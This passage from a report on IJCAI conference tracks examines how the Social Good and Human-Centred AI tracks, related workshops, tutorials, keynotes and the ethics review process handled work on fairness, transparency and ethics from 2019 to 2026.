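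Like the self-driving paper in the Social Good track, this one may have started in the main track, since its submission number is 1208 and the other ten are numbered 8460 or above. IJCAI banned transfers out of the Human-Centred AI track but did not mention transfers into it.

### Room for ethical and legal analysis

Transparency is the ethical concern that fits the track best. Of the 22 papers from 2024 and 2025, six are mainly about explaining AI or helping people respond to its decisions. Michael Luck, who chaired the 2017 track on autonomy, co-wrote one of them, on how people judge a household robot's explanations. Explanations are easy to turn into a technical method and test with users, which is harder to do with questions of rights or ownership.

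In a 2024 paper, Boris Debic and Luka Medvidovic consider who should own the models and data when AI is personalised for people who need care, and how to protect privacy. They review action by the US Congress and the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, and discuss possible solutions such as building AI from separate modules. In the abstract, they present the paper as a contribution to "public discussion" and describe no experiment or new method. The paper would have suited the 2024 category of technical position statements, though IJCAI's list does not show its type.

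Debic and Medvidovic's paper would probably have been harder to get accepted under the 2025 rules. IJCAI still welcomed work that started from ethics or regulation, but required it to produce a technical advance. They might have needed to build and test a modular system, such as one that lets patients keep or delete the part containing their personal data.

The 2026 wording is narrower again. In 2025, authors could base a design on social or ethical considerations in a particular task if they justified this systematically. In 2026, IJCAI added that they should identify those considerations through "systematic empirical evaluation of human-factors", which means studying people. A philosophical argument that a system wrongs its users would no longer be enough by itself. Authors could still start from AI regulation without such a study, but they would need a technical result.

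Empirical work that tests an ethical assumption has a better chance. In 2024 Tomu Tominaga and colleagues studied algorithmic recourse, which tells people how to reverse an AI decision, such as what a rejected loan applicant should change. Researchers usually assume that people will accept the plan that requires the least change. In a study of 362 people, whether they accepted a plan did not depend on the size of the change. Their willingness to act on a plan was highest for the smallest change but did not vary among larger ones. The finding directly affects how researchers evaluate recourse methods, so the paper could perhaps have met the later rules too.

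None of the 11 papers from 2025 is mainly an ethical or legal analysis. A legal scholar working without a partner would not easily fit the Social Good track either, so the main track or a workshop would be safer.

### The 2026 papers and the end of the plan

IJCAI's lists for 2024 and 2025 do not give the total number of papers submitted to the track, so readers cannot calculate its acceptance rate or tell how many papers were out of scope. For 2026, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI, 2026) reports that the main conference and associated tracks together accepted 858 of 6,342 full submissions (13.53%), but it does not give separate figures for the Human-Centred AI track. A list of the track's 2026 papers does not seem to be public either, so the effect of the new emphasis on reproducibility is still unknown.

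The three-year plan ended with the Bremen conference in August 2026. IJCAI never set a date for the promised summary of results, and the calls for 2025 and 2026 do not mention it. There seems to be no call yet for a 2027 edition, but it is too early to conclude that the track has ended. On 10 December, Bhatt (2025) invited submissions to the 2026 track in *IJCAI-ECAI 2026 (Special Track) / Human-Centred Artificial Intelligence. Bremen, Germany*, only about a month before abstracts were due.

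## Workshops, tutorials and ethics review

Researchers whose work fits neither special track can present it at an IJCAI workshop or submit it to the main track, which has had a subject area for AI ethics since at least 2021. Since 2022, IJCAI has also asked reviewers to look for ethical problems in submissions on any subject. Several of these routes are older than the two tracks, which helps show how much the tracks added.

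### Workshops

IJCAI's *Workshops* (2021) lists 38 workshops for 2021, and IJCAI (2022) counted 32 for 2022. Most were on technical subjects, but a few each year dealt with the social effects of AI. The table shows five workshops from 2019 to 2025.

| Workshop | Main topics | Formal proceedings |
|---|---|---|
| AI for Social Good, 2019 and 2020 | Health, opportunity and sustainable development; ethical use of AI | No |
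| AISafety, 2021 and 2022 | Safety engineering for AI, including ethical and legal issues | Yes |
| Ethics and Trust in Human-AI Collaboration, 2023 | Moral decisions by machines; people and AI working together | Yes |
| Trustworthy AI, 2024 | Fairness, transparency, privacy, security and audits | No |
| Explainable AI, 2024 and 2025 | How to explain AI systems, and how people use the explanations | No |

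#### AI for Social Good

The workshop most closely related to the Social Good track is AI for Good (2019). Its organisers asked how AI could help to solve social problems and how people could use it in an "ethical, inclusive, and accountable manner". They invited research papers of up to four pages, which could be unfinished or already published elsewhere, and position papers of up to three pages, which could describe an open problem or a neglected point of view.

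The next edition took place online on 7 and 8 January 2021, as part of the delayed 2020 conference. The workshop's web page from the Harvard research centre CRCS, *IJCAI 2020 AI for Social Good workshop*, lists "Ethics" and "Fairness and biases" among its topics. Of the 37 contributed papers in the programme, 14 (38%) have titles about fairness, bias or discrimination. One was about the trade-off between fairness and privacy, and another was about fair search results. Francesca Foffano and colleagues asked whether the European strategy on AI really promotes social good, a policy question that would suit neither special track.

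By comparison, about 14% of the Social Good track's papers in 2024 and 17% in 2025 dealt with fairness or ethics. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the workshop's papers were shorter and were classified by title rather than abstract. But the gap is wide, and the workshop took place the year IJCAI dropped the questions about safeguards and privacy from its wellbeing track.

The workshop seems to have shaped the Social Good track. Its organisers wanted to "share the current state of research and practice", and the track's descriptions for 2022, 2025 and 2026 repeat nearly the whole sentence containing this phrase. Some of the same people took part in both, including Phebe Vayanos, who spoke at the January 2021 workshop about fair ways to allocate scarce help to homeless people and co-chaired the track in 2025.

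In 2021 new organisers ran the workshop, and their description emphasised COVID-19 and dropped the question about ethical use. The official list for 2022, the track's first year, has no workshop of that name. The track may therefore have replaced the workshop, giving authors a formal publication but less encouragement to write about fairness.

#### Safety, harm and trust

AISafety brought together AI researchers and safety engineers, who design systems such as aircraft so that failures do not hurt people. The organisers argued that the assumptions behind traditional safety engineering no longer hold when machines learn and act more independently. They were also interested in future systems, including artificial general intelligence, which would match people across most tasks.

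The papers appeared in CEUR Workshop Proceedings, an online series, according to dblp's *AISafety@IJCAI 2021* (2021) and researchr's *Proceedings of the Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2022* (2022). Authors gained a citable publication but probably could not submit the same paper to the main track later, because IJCAI's 2022 guideline treats anything with a standard serial or book number as formally published.

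Another workshop, on the adverse impacts of AI, met in 2021 and 2022. Its 2021 description covered misinformation, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or sound), breaches of privacy, and ways to prevent such harm. Francesca Rossi, who had co-chaired the first Social Good track, co-edited the 2023 proceedings of the workshop on ethics and trust (dblp, *ETHAICS@IJCAI 2023*, 2023). One invited speaker, Vincent Conitzer, discussed how and why machines might learn moral decisions from people.

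IJCAI's 2024 workshop on trustworthy AI took four-page papers and gave each at least two double-blind reviews. It welcomed methods for auditing data and models, and was particularly interested in developing countries and underrepresented communities. It did not require authors to have a partner, so it suited audits of bias better than the Social Good track did, but it offered no formal publication.

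### Where the tracks and other events met

The explainable AI workshop is directly linked to the Human-Centred AI track and is older than it, having already been on the 2022 programme. The XAI workshop (2024) called for work on three special themes: how people use explanations, how to explain a series of decisions by an autonomous system, and how to make machine learning models understandable. The first theme included trust, ethics and people's ability to contest an automated decision. Papers could be seven or four pages long, excluding references.

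The track announced its 2024 results on 16 May, eight days after the workshop's deadline. The workshop's organisers therefore set a late deadline of 18 May, only for papers the track had rejected. Authors had to submit the IJCAI reviews with their paper and could describe any changes. They had two days, which was enough time to correct an explanation or soften a claim but probably not to run another study with participants.

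In 2025, the XAI workshop again encouraged submissions of papers rejected from the track and asked for their IJCAI reviews, this time under its ordinary deadline of 9 May. Authors could present their work to specialists and still publish the paper elsewhere. It is unclear how many used this option.

The Social Good track was linked to the IJCAI AI for Good Symposium in Africa. The second symposium met in Dakar, Senegal, on 6 September 2024 at the Deep Learning Indaba, an annual gathering of African machine learning researchers. Georgina Curto, then a co-chair of the track, was one of the organisers. In July 2022 IJCAI was still planning to hold its 2023 conference in Cape Town, which probably explains that year's preference for African charities, but the conference was not held in Africa.

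IJCAI (2024) accepted papers only from registered Indaba attendees and asked that the work relate to one of the Sustainable Development Goals (SDGs). Selected students and young researchers had ten minutes to present and five for questions. They then received advice on IJCAI's publication rules and could revise their papers for a special volume. The volume was published, and IJCAI's *All Proceedings* lists it separately from the proceedings of the 2024 conference in Jeju.

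The symposium extended the track's theme to people who might never have submitted to the main conference. Unlike the track, it did not require work with a partner in its call. A separate volume may carry less prestige than the main proceedings, but the mentoring addressed a practical barrier that a call for papers cannot remove.

### The 2022 panel and tutorials

The Social Good track held a one-hour panel called "Trustworthy AI for Good" on 27 July 2022. Rossi moderated, and the panellists were Virginia Dignum, Carles Sierra and Milind Tambe. In its description, IJCAI distinguished AI for good, which applies AI to social problems, from trustworthy AI, which aims at properties such as fairness, transparency and robustness. Ideally, researchers would use trustworthy methods to solve social problems, and the panel was to discuss how the two fields could learn from each other.

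The description shows that the organisers knew useful applications are not automatically fair or transparent. However, they addressed this concern in a discussion rather than in the track's main criteria for papers.

Tutorials, which teach a subject to researchers from other areas, covered little ethics in 2022. None of the 27 in that year's programme has ethics, explainability or bias in its title. The nearest is "Constraints in Fair Division". Fair division is the study of how to share things among people who want different amounts or different items, as when heirs divide an estate. It can help allocate scarce resources, but it is a different subject from discrimination by AI systems.

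Transparency was more prominent in the keynote talks. In 2022, two years before the Human-Centred AI track began, two of the eight speakers addressed it. Tim Miller spoke on the future of explainable AI, and Mihaela van der Schaar spoke on making machine learning in medicine easier to interpret.

### Ethics review

IJCAI introduced ethics review in 2022, as a trial that it called "light-weight". The reason it gave was growing concern, inside and outside the AI community, about the ethical challenges of AI research. The first Ethics Chair was Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales. IJCAI described the procedure as follows:

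1. Reviewers flag "glaring violations" of ethical principles, using a section of the review form.
2. The Ethics Chair examines the flagged papers.
3. In most cases, the authors must revise the paper to discuss the problem and suggest how to reduce it.
4. In rare cases, the programme chair can reject the paper on the Ethics Chair's advice.

An ethics statement about the research and its wider effects is optional, as it was in 2021, but IJCAI recommends one for work with sensitive data or tasks. In its 2025 call for the Social Good track, IJCAI described its ethics policy as consistent with 2023 and 2024, and let the track's own chairs reject a paper on ethical grounds. IJCAI kept the main steps in 2026.

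The 2022 organisers had no formal code of ethics and pointed authors to other organisations' codes. IJCAI has since adopted one, based on the 2023 guidelines of CVPR, a computer vision conference. Under the code, authors should consider whether their work could injure living beings, threaten privacy or human rights, extend harmful surveillance, deceive people or damage the environment. A paper with direct potential for harm should discuss that harm. The 2024 Social Good track paper on a system for scoring teachers' clothing would probably need such a discussion, even though the ethics statement is formally optional.

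The code also differs from the calls in having IJCAI refer flagged papers to an ethics committee rather than a single Ethics Chair. Marija Slavkovik, who held the post of Ethics Chair in 2024, doubted whether one person should make such decisions. In the University of Bergen's *Can Extra Chairs Make Research More Ethical and Inclusive?* (2024), she explained that judgments of what is unethical vary with culture and personal bias, and that many AI projects can serve both good and bad purposes. She called for a discussion of how effective ethics chairs are.

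IJCAI does not seem to have published figures on how many papers reviewers flagged or chairs rejected. In 2022 it promised to report on the ethics review trial at a special meeting during the conference. The programme lists no special meeting on ethics, although the organisers may have reported at the annual business meeting.

NeurIPS, another large AI conference, sent 502 papers (3.77% of submissions) to ethics review in 2023 and 474 (4.37%) in 2022 (NeurIPS, 2023). At those rates, IJCAI's reviewers would have flagged roughly 210 to 245 of the 5,600 or so papers submitted in 2024, which is a lot for one Ethics Chair. The real number could be much lower, since IJCAI asks reviewers to flag only glaring violations.

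Ethics review reaches far more authors than any special track, but it has a different purpose. It can make researchers who submit a face recognition paper think about surveillance, though it does not give researchers who study surveillance a better chance of acceptance.

### Ethics and fairness in the main track

That researcher would probably submit to the main track's ethics area. It is not certain when this area began. The dblp bibliography lists five papers from 2020 under "AI Ethics", but the contents list in Bessiere has no such heading for that year. By 2021, the main-track areas in Zhou included "AI Ethics, Trust, Fairness".

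On either date, the area predates the Social Good and Human-Centred AI tracks, so neither track can have caused it. The 2019 wellbeing track, with its questions about standards and safeguards, was early enough to have had some influence, but there is no direct evidence that it did.

The area has remained in use, and its papers overlap with the themes of both tracks. A 2023 paper listed on the website papers.cool (2023) covers kidney exchanges, which match patients with donors when a willing relative is incompatible. The researchers developed algorithms that share the chance of a transplant fairly between groups of patients, with mathematical guarantees. A 2024 paper listed on the same site (papers.cool, 2024) presents a hidden watermark for detecting deepfakes, with an average accuracy above 94% even after heavy loss of image quality.

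A paper in papers.cool (2025) tested how language models respond to headlines designed to bring out bias. Averaging several models' answers could make the bias worse because the models were too alike, while combining models with people reduced it. Neither this study nor the largely mathematical kidney paper would have easily fitted the Social Good track's criteria.

It is harder to compare numbers, because IJCAI's contents lists name the areas without giving the number of papers in each.

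In 2024, the main track probably published more research on fairness than the Social Good track did, though this is an inference and not a count. According to the University of Bergen, IJCAI accepted 14% of more than 5,600 submissions to the main track and three special tracks, or about 780 papers. Roughly 700 of these were in the main track. The Social Good track had about seven papers on fairness or ethics that year, so the main track would match it if only 1% of its papers were on these subjects. The five papers from 2020 were already 0.8% of the main track, before the heading included trust and fairness.

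The case for the tracks is stronger for applied work. The AI for Social Good workshop offered authors only a talk or poster and a link to their paper. In 2022 the new track accepted 33 of 171 submissions (19%, compared with 15% in the main track) and published the accepted papers in the main proceedings. Some of those teams might have submitted to the main track anyway, as IJCAI had encouraged researchers in sustainability and health to do from 2016 to 2018, but nobody seems to have asked them.
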